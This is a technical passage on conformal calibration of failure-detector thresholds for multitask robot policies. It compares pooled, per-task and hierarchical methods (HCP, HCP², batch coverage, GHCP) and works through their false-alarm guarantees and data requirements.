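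The training method of Park and colleagues could make a single threshold work across tasks. For each pair of a failed and a successful rollout in a training batch, it penalizes the detector unless the failure's maximum score exceeds the success's maximum score by a set margin. The two rollouts can come from different tasks, so training pushes the maximum scores of successes in all tasks below those of failures in all tasks. If this separation held perfectly on new rollouts, one threshold placed in the gap would make no errors on any task.

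Calibration at 5% would place the threshold below that gap, where 5% of successes still exceed it. But a wide gap would make it possible to calibrate at the stricter level that protects every task (0.5% for ten equal tasks), because raising the threshold would no longer reduce detections. This is the best argument for improving the score, since a good enough score would give every known task its own guarantee without splitting the calibration data by task.

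The score would have to be very good. In the earlier ten-task example, the score had an AUROC of 0.96 within each task, and a level of 0.5% left most failures undetected on nine tasks. Catching 80% of the failures on those nine tasks would require an AUROC above 0.999 within each task. *SAFE*'s best AUROC on seen tasks is 0.93, in simulation. Park and colleagues report newer, more encouraging results on two real-robot task sets, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 on seen tasks, averaged over levels of 15 to 25%. This implies that at most about 7% of successes set off an alarm, well below the nominal levels. An overall rate that low limits how high the false-alarm rate can be on any one task. In simulation, their balanced accuracy on seen tasks is between 0.85 and 0.89.

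However, a more accurate score does not necessarily make tasks more alike. A failure zone shows that failures on different tasks resemble each other, but false alarms depend on whether the highest-scoring successes are also alike across tasks. Ma and colleagues label the steps where a robot goes wrong as failures even if it later recovers and succeeds. A detector that learns these labels well should give high scores to successful rollouts that include a recovery. Such rollouts are presumably more common on hard tasks, so better accuracy at each step could widen the differences between tasks in false alarms per rollout. Their measure would not show this because it counts timesteps.

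To support the reply, researchers would have to count false alarms task by task at a pooled threshold and show that the differences shrink as the score improves. Fifty held-out successes per task would be enough to find large gaps. If researchers flagged every task with six or more false alarms, they would have a 95% chance of flagging a task whose true rate is 20% and a 4% chance of flagging one whose true rate is 5%. For most tasks, this would take little beyond the scores that researchers already compute. Tasks that the policy rarely completes would need many more rollouts, and a pooled threshold is also most suspect for these tasks. The policy completes the moka-pot task about once in 50 attempts, so collecting 50 successes would take about 2,500 rollouts, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a real arm.

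## The case for a separate threshold for each task

Tasks with separate thresholds can still share one detector. A user with a multitask detector can replace its single threshold with a table of thresholds, one for each task, and look up the right one when the robot receives its instruction. The limit on false alarms then holds for each task separately.

The method predates robot failure detectors. In *Mondrian Confidence Machine*, Vovk, Lindsay and colleagues (2003) modified conformal prediction to work within categories. Vovk (2012) gives the version for split conformal prediction in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. His motivating example is a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, so the 5% figure describes neither group. Software libraries now include the method. One library's documentation page, MAPIE's *Mondrian Conformal Prediction*,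 describes it as particularly useful when the user already knows the groups, which is usually the case for a robot's tasks.

### Sorting and counting within a task

With tasks as the categories, the procedure is as follows.

1. Before looking at any calibration scores, fix a rule that assigns every rollout to one task.
2. Choose a level α for each task. The levels can differ.
3. For task g, collect n_g successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector.
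4. Set the task's threshold as for a robot with a single task, at the k_g-th smallest maximum, with k_g = ⌈(n_g+1)(1−α)⌉.
5. When the robot starts task g, use that task's threshold for the whole rollout.

The proof is the earlier counting argument, applied within one task. If the next rollout is a success on task g, and its maximum is exchangeable with the n_g calibration maxima from that task, then without ties

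P(false alarm | success, task g) = (n_g+1−k_g)/(n_g+1) ≤ α.

The bound holds for every value of n_g, so it applies whether the user decided in advance how many successes to collect or sorted a mixed batch by task.

The rule that sorts rollouts into categories can draw on the detector's training data or on facts about a rollout such as its instruction, but the user must not adjust it after seeing the calibration scores. Suppose a user has 39 successful rollouts of one task, moves the ten with the highest maximum scores into a new category called "difficult", and calibrates on the other 29 at a level of 10%. The threshold is then the 27th smallest of the original 39 maximum scores, and a new success will exceed it with probability 13/40, or 32.5%.

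Vovk expresses the alarm rule as a p-value. It equals (k+1)/(n_g+1), where k is the number of the task's n_g calibration maxima that are at least as high as the new rollout's score. The alarm sounds when the p-value is α or less. With 39 calibration successes, three of them higher than the new score, the p-value is 4/40, or 0.10. This rule gives the same alarms as the threshold and also puts the tasks on a common scale. A score of 0.7 on one task and 0.3 on another may both mean that only one success in ten scores that high.

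Pooled calibration already conditions on the outcome, because it uses only successes. Vovk describes conditioning on the true outcome as a way to control the equivalents of false-positive and false-negative rates. Per-task calibration conditions on the task as well.

Per-task calibration compares a rollout only with others from the same task, so unlike pooling, it makes no assumption about how often each task occurs. In the earlier ten-task example, a change in the mix of tasks could raise the overall false-alarm rate under the pooled threshold to 20%. With separate thresholds, each set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the overall rate stays at 5% for any mix.

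### An operator runs one task, not the average

The best reason to accept the extra work of per-task thresholds is that the average false-alarm rate across tasks can differ greatly from the rate on the task a robot is performing. In the ten-task example, the overall rate is 5%, but no single task is near that rate, and the tenth is at 39%.

The policy completes the tenth task in 90 of 100 attempts. Over those attempts, an operator who supervises only that task gets about 35 false alarms and 10 correct ones with the pooled threshold, compared with 4 or 5 false alarms and 8 correct ones with a threshold set for the task. The per-task threshold misses two failures that the pooled one catches, but most of its alarms are correct, so the operator has a reason to respond to them. With the pooled threshold, more than three alarms in four are false, and the operator will probably start to dismiss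 them or switch the monitor off for that task. The detection rate on the task then falls from 99% to zero in practice, although the calibration was correct.

Tasks with the most failures benefit most from separate thresholds, since pooling protects them least. With separate thresholds, these tasks have the same limit on false alarms as every other task, but their low success rates make data collection take more work.

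A company that cares only about the total number of interruptions across its fleet of robots has a fair reason to watch the average false-alarm rate, but not to share a threshold across tasks. In the ten-task example, separate thresholds raise the overall detection rate from 63% to 80% at the same overall false-alarm rate. If interruptions do more harm on some tasks, the company can set a different false-alarm level for each. Vovk makes the same point about spam filters, which do more harm by discarding a real email than by letting an unwanted one through. A robot that sorts laundry could run at a false-alarm level of 10%, while one that pours hot liquid, where stopping halfway is itself risky, could run at 2%.

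Per-task calibration doesn't make a weak score informative. One of the detectors that Schneider and colleagues tested raised an alarm in every fallen-cup rollout. A separate threshold would have reduced the false alarms. Whether it would still have caught failures depends on how far they scored above the successes, which we can't tell from the alarm counts. If the two sets of scores overlapped completely, the detector would almost never have raised an alarm with a separate threshold, even when the robot failed.

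### The minimum number of rollouts

Each task has to reach the minimum of 1/α − 1 successes by itself, because rollouts from other tasks do not count towards it.

| Level (α) | Successes needed per task | Successes needed for ten tasks | Average attempts per task if 30% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 30 |
| 5% | 19 | 190 | 63 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 | 330 |

A pooled threshold needs only the numbers in the second column in total, across all tasks. The last column uses the low end of the success rates that *SAFE* gives for unfamiliar tasks. For the moka-pot task, 19 successes would take about 950 attempts.

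If a task has fewer successes than the minimum, the robot runs it without a working monitor, and a user who sees only a list of tasks calibrated "at 5%" might not notice. One option is to raise the level for that task. For example, twelve successes are enough for a finite threshold at 1/13, or 7.7%.

### How far a task's actual rate can stray

The per-task guarantee is still an average over calibration sets. An operator keeps one threshold per task, so it matters how much the true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets.

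For 19 successes and a level of 5%, the distribution is simple. Replace each calibration maximum with the share of all the task's successful rollouts that would score higher. If the rollouts are independent and the scores have no ties, these shares are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima, so its false-alarm rate R is the smallest of the 19 shares. R exceeds a value r only if all 19 shares do, which gives

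P(R > r) = (1 − r)^19.

This is the Beta(1, 19) distribution. Its mean is 1/20, the 5% the user asked for, but it is skewed. Half of all calibration sets produce a rate below 3.6%, while 38% produce one above 5%. The probability of a rate above 10% is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. In general, R follows a Beta(n+1−k, k) distribution, and Vovk gives an equivalent formula in terms of the binomial distribution.

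The user draws from this distribution once for each task. If ten tasks have independent calibration sets of 19 successes, the probability that at least one has a true rate above 10% is 1 − (1 − 0.135)^10, or about 77%. The highest of the ten rates has an even chance of exceeding 13%. More data per task narrows the spread, as the table shows for a level of 5%.

| Successes per task | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Rate that 1 threshold in 20 exceeds | Chance that one task exceeds 10% | Chance that at least one of ten tasks exceeds 10% |
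|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest maximum | 5.0% | 14.6% | 13.5% | 77% |
| 39 | Second largest | 5.0% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 60% |
| 100 | Fifth largest | 5.0% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 21% |

So a user who calibrates ten tasks on 19 successes each should expect a few of them to exceed the nominal false-alarm rate. These errors are random and shrink as the user collects more rollouts, whereas the 39% rate in the pooled example remains however large the calibration set becomes. They are also usually smaller than the errors pooling causes. With 19 successes per task, the chance that any of the ten tasks has a false-alarm rate of 39% or more is less than one in a thousand.

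### Paying for a promise about the threshold in hand

Some users will want a guarantee about the threshold they actually have, for example that its true false-alarm rate is at most 5% with probability 95% over the draw of the calibration set. If the threshold is the largest of n maxima, this holds when 0.95^n is at most 0.05, which takes 59 successes instead of 19. To have 95% confidence that all ten tasks are below 5% at once, the user needs 103 successes for each task, or 1,030 in total instead of 190.

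Vovk also offers a simpler formula, based on a general inequality for averages, but it would require at least 600 successes per task for the same 5% and 95%. The exact binomial calculation is better for samples as small as those in robotics.

The stronger guarantee also means catching fewer failures. A threshold at the largest of 59 maxima has an average false-alarm rate of 1.7%, well below the 5% limit, because the guarantee requires a safety margin. In the ten-task example, a threshold at the largest of 19 maxima catches 72% of failures on average, while one at the largest of 59 catches 57%. With unlimited calibration data, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 80%. Larger samples recover some of the loss because they permit a lower threshold. The guarantee still holds with the threshold at the second-largest maximum from 93 successes, or at the fifth-largest from 181.

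For most robots, the ordinary guarantee with 40 to 100 successes per task seems a more sensible target than the high-probability one. An operator can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 8% on one task if the average is 5%, and will notice a much higher rate within a few dozen rollouts. The high-probability guarantee is easier to justify when a false alarm is itself dangerous, as it might be when a robot is holding a patient's tissue.

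### Robot monitors with a threshold for each task

Early conformal monitors for learned policies were calibrated per task by default, because each policy did a single task, such as putting a square on a peg or folding a towel. A policy's successful rollouts therefore all came from the same task. Agia describes STAC, a 2024 monitor that measures how far each new plan of a policy disagrees with the overlapping part of the previous plan. STAC sums these differences over the rollout, so the total never falls and its maximum is the final value. The threshold is a percentile of the final values from successful rollouts. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns its scores from successes alone and replaces the constant threshold with a band that varies over time. The choice between separate and shared thresholds arose only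 when one policy began to do many tasks.

Huang and colleagues likewise train a separate policy for each of their four surgical tasks. They calibrate 14 combinations of score and camera view in the same way, with 19 successes per task at a level of 5%, and count the false alarms for each task. Their main score raised two false alarms in 20 successful rollouts on one task, placing a ring over a post, and none in 60 on the other three. A correctly calibrated threshold of this kind produces two or more false alarms in 20 rollouts 26% of the time, so the result on the ring task could be chance, even though it is twice the intended rate.

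Across all 14 combinations, each of the four tasks had six false alarms in 280 checks, a rate of 2.1%. The exact match is a coincidence, and the checks are not independent because the scores share the same rollouts. Still, there is no sign that calibrated detectors generally raised too many alarms on any one task. By contrast, when given wrist-camera video, a vision-language model that gave uncalibrated yes-or-no verdicts raised false alarms in 13 of 20 successes on the ring task and in none on the other tasks.

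Huang and colleagues also checked how much their results depend on the choice of rollouts and on the random starting point for training. Over 500 random divisions of the successes into 19 for calibration and 20 for testing, the main score's detection rate averaged 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Over four training runs from different starting points, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the main model's 2.5% was partly luck. When they replaced the constant thresholds with bands adapted from FAIL-Detect, the false alarms disappeared, but the detection rate fell from 95.6% to 87.5%.

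Römer, Seeliger and colleagues fine-tuned a single VLA on three real-robot tasks, so they could have pooled the tasks, but they set a separate threshold for each. Each threshold is the 90th percentile of the maximum scores from that task's successful rollouts, using ten rollouts per task on the real robot and 20 in simulation. They omit the "+1" correction. With ten rollouts, the threshold is therefore roughly the ninth smallest maximum, which a new successful rollout exceeds with probability 2/11, or 18%, instead of the intended 10%.

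Their test rollouts on the real robot included new background objects, such as fruit or a pan, that were absent from the calibration rollouts. Their main score measures how much two separately trained copies of the policy disagree. With this score, the detector raised false alarms in 29% of successful rollouts when the robot put a bowl on a plate, 1% when it stacked bowls and 10% when it put a brick in a drawer, averaged over three draws of calibration rollouts. The rates therefore differed between tasks even though each task had its own threshold. Some of the gap could be chance, since there were fewer than 30 successes per task on average, but the new objects also break the exchangeability that the bound depends on.

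In the simulations, the main problem appears to be the change in conditions between calibration and testing. On a single task with no such change, the score's false-alarm rate was 11%, close to the 10% target. On ten household tasks with altered test scenes, it averaged 34%, even though each task had its own threshold.

The experiments also suggest how unstable a threshold based on ten rollouts can be. Another score, which measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, raised false alarms in 64% of successful bowl-stacking rollouts. This rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points over the three calibration draws, although the test rollouts were the same each time.

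### What counts as a task

A per-task guarantee is only as specific as the definition of the task. "Put the bowl on the plate" could mean one bowl in one kitchen or any bowl in any kitchen. A broad definition makes it easier to collect enough successes, but it brings back the problem of pooling within the task. The limit α/w applies to parts of a task as it does to tasks in a pool. If a tenth of a task's successes happen under evening light, a 5% guarantee for the task allows a false-alarm rate of up to 50% under that light. A narrow definition avoids this but leaves fewer rollouts in each category. Grouping similar tasks is a compromise.

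The wording of an instruction can also matter. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues report that one VLA completed 79% of its rollouts on a set of long household tasks, but only 6% when they altered the instructions. A reworded request for the same result may be a different task for the policy, even if a person would consider it the same. Successes collected with the original wording may then be a poor guide to normal scores with the new wording.

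Physical conditions also affect the false-alarm rate. In the same simulations, with thresholds from unaltered scenes, the main score had a false-alarm rate of 23% when objects were in new places and 46% when the camera had moved. A user who expects the camera to move could include rollouts with a moved camera in the calibration set, or set a separate threshold for each camera position.

This subdivision cannot continue down to individual starting scenes. Vovk proves that no method can give a useful guarantee for every exact input when each one has zero probability of recurring. For failure scores, this implies that a threshold valid for each exact starting scene, whatever the distribution of scores, would have to be infinite at least 95% of the time at a level of 5%. Although a robot will never see exactly the same camera image twice, it can attempt the same instruction 100 times, so the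 result does not apply to tasks.

A shared detector may already produce a good score for a task that the robot has never completed, but per-task calibration cannot turn that score into an alarm until the robot has succeeded at the task a minimum number of times. The robot therefore has no calibrated alarm during its first attempts, when the operator knows least about how well it will do.

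## The case for treating tasks as random draws

Hierarchical calibration can set an alarm threshold for a task the robot has never tried, provided that this task and the known ones are random draws from the same population. It uses the known tasks to estimate how much scores vary between tasks, and sets the threshold to allow for that variation. Statisticians developed the method for other grouped data, such as repeated measurements on patients or test scores from several classrooms. The robot failure detectors described so far do not use it.

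### Two layers of chance

The method assumes two steps of random sampling. First, a task is drawn from the population, and each task has its own distribution of maximum scores for successful rollouts. Then individual successful rollouts of that task are drawn, so their maximum scores follow the task's distribution. The user has rollouts from K calibration tasks sampled this way and wants to limit false alarms on task K+1, which will be sampled the same way.

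Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, developed the first conformal methods for this model. They distinguish predicting an observation in a new group from predicting a new observation in a group that already has data. In the second case, a user can apply ordinary conformal prediction within the group, as per-task calibration does.

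The ordinary proof of conformal coverage fails for a rollout from a new task. Suppose the calibration set has 100 successful rollouts from each of ten tasks. If their 1,000 maximum scores and the new rollout's maximum were exchangeable, the user could calibrate at a level as low as 0.1%. But each calibration rollout has 99 others from the same task, usually with similar scores, while the new rollout has no others from its task. Swapping the new rollout with an old one changes this pattern, so the 1,001 maxima are not exchangeable.

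Suppose, as an extreme case, that all successes of a task score almost the same, while different tasks score very differently. By symmetry, the new task has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten calibration tasks. If it does, all of its successes will trigger false alarms, even with the threshold at the highest calibration score. The false-alarm probability is therefore 9.1%, and another 1,000 rollouts of the same ten tasks would not lower it. A user could add a safety margin above the highest score, but for any such rule, some population of tasks has gaps wide enough to exceed the margin.

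In milder cases, extra rollouts from the same tasks help a little. If scores vary as much between tasks as within them, 500 rollouts from ten tasks give about as precise an estimate of the population's average score as one rollout from each of 20 tasks.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, replace ordinary exchangeability with hierarchical exchangeability. This condition requires that the joint distribution stay the same when the tasks are reordered, with each task's batch of rollouts kept together, and when the rollouts within any one task are reordered. The number of rollouts can depend on the task because it counts as part of the batch. A user can therefore attempt every task 50 times and keep only the successes. Tasks with no successes drop out, however, so the guarantee covers only the kind of task that yields at least one success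 in 50 attempts.

### One score from each task

The simplest method from Dunn and colleagues restores ordinary exchangeability by keeping one successful rollout, picked at random, from each of the K tasks and discarding the rest. The maxima of these K rollouts and the maximum of a rollout from the new task are exchangeable, since each comes from a different random task. The usual formula then gives the threshold, with K in place of n. At a level of 10%, nine tasks are enough for a finite threshold, which is the largest of the nine maxima. The guarantee is exact, but the threshold depends heavily on which rollouts the user picks.

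A second method repeats the draw many times and averages the resulting p-values. Dunn and colleagues proved only that its error rate stays below 2α, although in their simulations it was close to α. Lee and colleagues later proved that the error rate is at most α.

The one-sided form of "double conformal" calibration first computes an ordinary conformal threshold for each task at level α/2, then applies the conformal formula to these K thresholds, again at α/2. A false alarm on the new task requires either that the rollout score above its own task's threshold or that this threshold be higher than the final one. Each has a probability of at most α/2. The method needs equal numbers of rollouts per task, and at a level of 10% it needs at least 19 tasks with 19 successes each. Dunn and colleagues found that it makes far fewer errors than the level allows, so its thresholds are higher than necessary.

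Dunn and colleagues' remaining method averages the tasks' score distributions, giving each task equal weight, and takes a percentile of the average. If every task supplies the same number of rollouts, this is almost the same as pooled calibration. They proved that the method's error rate approaches α as the number of tasks grows, but gave no bound for a fixed number of tasks.

### Reserving weight for the new task

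Lee and colleagues correct the averaging method so that it has a guarantee for any number of tasks. Their hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP) gives each of the K calibration tasks a weight of 1/(K+1) and divides it equally among the task's rollouts. The last 1/(K+1) stands for the new task. Since its scores are unknown, HCP places this weight at infinity. The threshold T is the smallest number t for which

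Σ_k (1/(K+1)) · (share of task k's maxima at or below t) ≥ 1 − α.

If no finite number satisfies this, T is infinite. With one rollout per task, HCP reduces to ordinary conformal calibration.

The proof starts from a threshold q computed from the scores of all K+1 tasks, with weight 1/(K+1) each. The user cannot compute q because it requires the new task's full batch of scores.

1. By definition, at least 1−α of the total weight lies at or below q.
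2. Reordering the tasks, or the rollouts within a task, does not change q.
3. The rollouts within the new task are exchangeable, so the probability that its first rollout scores at or below q equals the expected share of its whole batch that does.
4. The tasks are exchangeable, so this expected share is the same for all K+1 tasks. It therefore equals their average, which step 1 puts at 1−α or more.
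5. Moving the new task's scores to infinity can only raise the threshold, so T is at least q. A rollout that exceeds T also exceeds q, and the probability of that is at most α.

HCP's equal task weights make a large difference when success rates vary across tasks. The moka-pot task's single success has a weight of 0.3% in the pool of 306 successes from Zhang and colleagues, but 9.1% in HCP. At a level of 10%, HCP could not set the threshold below that success's score. The equal weights also change the guarantee, which now limits the false-alarm rate averaged equally over tasks.

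Lee and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with a target error rate of 20%. An error is a true value outside the predicted interval. For a failure detector, this corresponds to a false alarm, and a wider interval corresponds to a higher threshold.

| Method | Error rate, 10 calibration groups | Interval width, 10 groups | Error rate, 50 calibration groups | Interval width, 50 groups |
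|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 14.5% | 5.4 | 18.7% | 3.8 |
| Averaged distributions | 23.4% | 4.4 | 20.5% | 3.7 |
| Double conformal | 10.6% | 5.7 | 3.7% | 6.3 |
| One observation per group | 18.2% | 4.8 | 19.5% | 3.9 |

With ten groups, averaging makes too many errors and HCP is cautious. With 50, the two nearly agree.

### The number of tasks limits the level

Because of the weight at infinity, T is finite only if α is at least 1/(K+1). The lowest usable level is therefore 25% with three calibration tasks, 12.5% with seven, and 9.1% with ten. More rollouts per task do not change these limits, as the extreme case above showed. *SAFE* calibrates on three tasks with its WidowX arm and on seven in LIBERO, so HCP could not be used at a 10% level in either case. The detector must also not have trained on the calibration tasks, which further limits how many are available.

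Above the limit, the threshold is still strict when there are few tasks. If every task has the same number of rollouts, T is the pooled percentile at (1−α)(K+1)/K. The last column of the table applies this formula to the earlier ten-task example, in which one task in ten scores 2 points higher than the rest. The column assumes the same proportion for every K and unlimited rollouts per task.

| Calibration tasks | Lowest usable level | Pooled percentile at α = 5% | Pooled percentile at α = 10% | Failures caught on ordinary tasks at α = 10% |
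|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.5% | none (infinite) | none (infinite) | 0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | none (infinite) | 99th | 21% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 99.75th | 94.5th | 62% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 96.9th | 91.8th | 73% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 95.95th | 90.9th | 76% |

With ten tasks, the HCP threshold is about 3.3, while a standard pooled threshold at the same nominal level is 1.72. On the nine ordinary tasks, HCP catches 21% of failures and the pooled threshold catches 78%.

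This is a large sacrifice, and in this example it makes the detector more cautious than a user needs. Suppose that a tenth of all tasks in the population score high, and that ten calibration tasks are drawn from it at random. By chance, the ten may include no high-scoring tasks, or several. Averaged over these possibilities, the false-alarm rate on a new task is about 11% with the pooled threshold and about 2% with HCP. The pooled threshold slightly exceeds its nominal 10%, and HCP stays far below it. HCP has to be this strict because its guarantee also covers populations with much larger gaps between tasks.

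Lee and colleagues also show that the averaging method is the same as HCP at a level of α + (1−α)/(K+1), where K is the number of tasks. A pooled threshold with equal numbers of rollouts per task therefore has a guarantee for new tasks, but a weaker one than its labeled level. With ten tasks, a threshold labeled 10% guarantees 18.2%, and one labeled 5% guarantees 13.6%. A user with ten tasks might reasonably take the simpler option of keeping the pooled threshold and reporting the level it actually guarantees. With 100 tasks, the threshold labeled 5% guarantees 5.9%, so the difference hardly matters.

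Since only the number of tasks counts towards the limit, a user who can collect 50 successful rollouts is better off taking them from as many tasks as possible. One success from each of 50 tasks allows a level of 2%, while ten successes from each of five tasks allow no level below 16.7%.

### Promises about more than the average task

HCP's guarantee is still an average. It holds over the draw of the calibration tasks, the new task and the rollout, and it leaves room for high false-alarm rates on some new tasks. Let R be the true false-alarm rate on the new task with the threshold in hand. HCP ensures that the mean of R is at most α. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its mean, then gives

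P(R > cα) ≤ 1/c for any c > 1.

At a 5% level, up to a quarter of new tasks could have a rate above 20%, and up to a tenth could have a rate above 50%.

Lee and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, second-moment coverage, which requires the mean of R² to be at most α². Applying Markov's inequality to R² gives a bound of 1/c² instead of 1/c. With α = 5%, at most 6.25% of new tasks can then have a rate above 20%, and at most 1% can have a rate above 50%.

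The method, called HCP², works with pairs of successful rollouts. If a task has false-alarm rate R, two independent successes on it both set off the alarm with probability R². This happens exactly when the lower of their two maximum scores exceeds the threshold. HCP² therefore replaces each task's scores with the lower score from every possible pair of its rollouts, then applies HCP to these at level α². The guarantee requires that tasks be independent draws, that rollouts be independent given their task, and that each task have at least two successes. If the number of successes depends on the task, the guarantee holds for a population weighted towards tasks likely to produce at least two.

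The main obstacle is the number of tasks, K. At level α, the threshold is finite only if K is at least 1/α² − 1, which means 99 tasks at a level of 10% and 399 at 5%. With ten tasks, the lowest usable level is about 30%.

Even with unlimited tasks, the stronger guarantee can make the detector miss more failures. In the ten-task population at a level of 10%, meeting it raises the threshold from 1.72 to 2.48. This lowers the false-alarm rate on high-scoring tasks from 61% to 32%, but it also lowers the detection rate on ordinary tasks from 78% to 51%.

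How much the stronger guarantee lowers the average error rate depends on how comparable the scores are. In one simulation by Lee and colleagues, some inputs were much noisier than others, and the target error rate was 20%. With a score that did not adjust for the noise, HCP² had to halve the average error rate, from 20% to 10%, to meet the stronger condition. With a score that divided each error by the estimated noise, the error rates were 19.8% for HCP and 19.2% for HCP². With a failure score that means the same thing on every task, the stronger guarantee would also lower the average error rate only slightly, though calibrating at 5% would still take hundreds of tasks.

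A user may care more about a new task's first few dozen rollouts than about its long-run false alarm rate. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee for a whole batch. Applied to failure detection, it guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the detector raises false alarms on at most a fraction α of the successful rollouts in the new task's batch, where the user chooses α and δ. The method computes an ordinary conformal threshold at level α for each of the K tasks, sorts the thresholds, and takes the one at position ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉.

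With ten tasks, 39 successes on each, α = 5% and δ = 10%, each task's threshold is the second-highest of its 39 rollout maxima, and the final threshold is the highest of these ten. With at least 90% probability, the new task will then have at most one false alarm in its first 39 successes. The proof requires only that whole batches, including their sizes, be exchangeable between tasks. Rollouts within a batch can depend on each other, for instance because they shared the same lighting.

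| Guarantee for a new task | Tasks needed | Successes needed per task |
|---|---|---|
| Average false-alarm rate of 5% (HCP) | 19 | 1 |
| Second-moment coverage at 5% (HCP²) | 399 | 2 |
| At most 5% false alarms in a batch, with 90% probability | 9 | 19 |
| At most 5% false alarms in a batch, with 95% probability | 19 | 19 |

Batch coverage seems to need few tasks, but 90% is a weak assurance because the new task can have any false-alarm rate in the remaining 10% of cases. The method also works poorly for tasks that the policy rarely completes. Three of the ten tasks in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues have too few successes for a finite threshold at 5%, so the final threshold would be finite only if δ were at least 4/11, or about 36%.

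The choice of δ also determines whether unusual tasks affect the final threshold. In the ten-task example with unlimited rollouts, nine tasks have thresholds of 1.64 and the tenth has 3.64. With δ = 10%, the final threshold is 3.64, and the detector catches 13% of failures on ordinary tasks. With δ = 20%, the final threshold is 1.64, and the detector catches 80% of those failures, but 64% of successes on a high-scoring task set off the alarm. No value of δ gives a threshold between these two.

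Duchi and colleagues had a similar problem with real data when they predicted dopamine concentrations from the readings of 15 electrodes. They treated each electrode as an environment and used five of them for training and calibration. They set δ to 33% because smaller values gave intervals that covered the entire possible range.

### Why no threshold can suit every unseen task

A user might also want the task-conditional guarantee to hold for new tasks, with a false-alarm rate of at most α on every one. No useful method can provide this without assumptions about the scores.

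Suppose a method guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α on every task, and one task is so rare that it almost never appears among the K calibration tasks. Suppose also that a second population is identical except that all successes on this rare task score above some number c. The calibration data look the same in both populations, so the method sets the same thresholds. For the guarantee to hold in the second population, the threshold for the rare task must be at least c with probability at least 1−α. The same argument works for any c, so the threshold must be infinite with probability at least 1−α. If α is 5%, the alarm would be off for that task at least 95% of the time. If scores cannot exceed 1, the threshold would be 1, with the same effect.

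Duchi and colleagues prove a version of this for batch coverage, when each environment has zero or very small probability. Their result covers methods that are given the environment's identity, so giving the calibration method the new task's instruction would not help by itself. The instruction identifies the task but does not establish what scores its successful rollouts will get.

Weaker guarantees are still possible. Duchi and colleagues show how to extend their guarantee to groups of environments that the user names in advance. A robot's tasks could be divided into families such as pouring, stacking and opening, with a limit on the average rate within each. But if the user calibrates each family separately, each needs its own calibration tasks. With forty tasks split equally among four families, the lowest average rate that could be guaranteed is 9.1% per family, compared with 2.4% for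 the whole population.

### Using the first few successes

The impossibility argument no longer applies once the robot has completed the new task a few times, because the user then has some scores from that task. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, used such scores in image classification, language processing and drug discovery. They trained a model on other tasks to predict a new task's cutoff from a handful of examples. They then used a further set of tasks to measure how far these predictions were typically off, and corrected the cutoff accordingly. Their guarantee, like HCP's, holds on average over tasks.

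Duchi and colleagues use early examples to estimate a new environment's scale. They compute a high percentile of a small sample of each environment's scores, divide the environment's other scores by it, and calibrate on the rescaled scores. This made their prediction sets smaller while keeping the guarantee. However, they used 20 or 30 examples from the new environment, and a robot with 19 successes on a task can already have its own threshold at the 5% level, so the interesting range for failure detection is fewer than 19 successes.

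*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this range. HCP cannot use early observations from the new group because an incomplete group is not exchangeable with complete ones. The paper's method, GHCP, picks a reference group at random, assigns its size to the new group, and removes it from the calibration set. The early observations fill part of the new group, and GHCP treats only the missing scores as infinite. It can also use half of the early observations to adapt the score to the new group.

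One simulation used ten groups of 21 observations for calibration. At a level of 5%, HCP gave infinite intervals, while GHCP gave finite ones once the new group had 14 observations. By the same formula, GHCP would need 11 if it used none of them to adapt the score. At a level of 10%, HCP's intervals were finite too, but GHCP's were about 60% narrower with 20 early observations from the new group.

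Mallick and colleagues also predicted incomes in Californian census areas at a level of 10%. Five observations from a new area reduced the average interval width from about $531,000 to $316,000, and 20 reduced it to $175,000. Ordinary conformal prediction within the area, with half the data used for training, gave infinitely wide intervals with fewer than 20 observations and intervals $211,000 wide with 20.

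A simpler result in the same paper, for groups of known size, shows how much a few successes from the new task can help. Suppose the user keeps five successes from each of three calibration tasks and has four from the new task. If every task counts as a batch of five, only one score is missing, and its weight is 1/4 × 1/5, or 5%. The threshold is the highest of the 19 available scores, and the next success on the new task exceeds it with a probability of at most 5%. HCP with three tasks can't guarantee a probability below 25%, and a threshold based on the new task alone would need 19 successes to guarantee 5%. However, one high-scoring calibration task can push the threshold above most of the new task's failures.

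GHCP also requires that a group's size be unrelated to the distribution of its scores, a condition that robot data can easily violate. If the user attempts every task 50 times and keeps only the successes, hard tasks will have smaller groups, and their successes will probably score higher. Collecting the same number of successes from every task, as *SAFE* did on its real arm, avoids the problem. Mallick and colleagues found that moderate violations need not have a large effect in practice, but the proof no longer applies when the condition is violated.

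### Whether tasks are random draws

All of these guarantees depend on the new task coming from the same population as the calibration tasks. The published experiments can't confirm this for robots. Mallick and colleagues picked 20 reference areas and one test area at random from 212, and Duchi and colleagues also divided their electrodes and wildlife cameras at random, which makes the groups exchangeable by design. Randomly dividing a robot benchmark into known and unseen tasks would also satisfy the assumption, but the results would support the guarantee only for that benchmark.

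Benchmark tasks are not a random sample of what people ask robots to do. Researchers choose tasks that fit the laboratory, that have outcomes they can judge clearly, and that the policy completes at least sometimes. If the requests in deployment are harder or less familiar, the detector will probably give successful rollouts higher scores than it did in calibration, and the false alarm rate will exceed the stated level.

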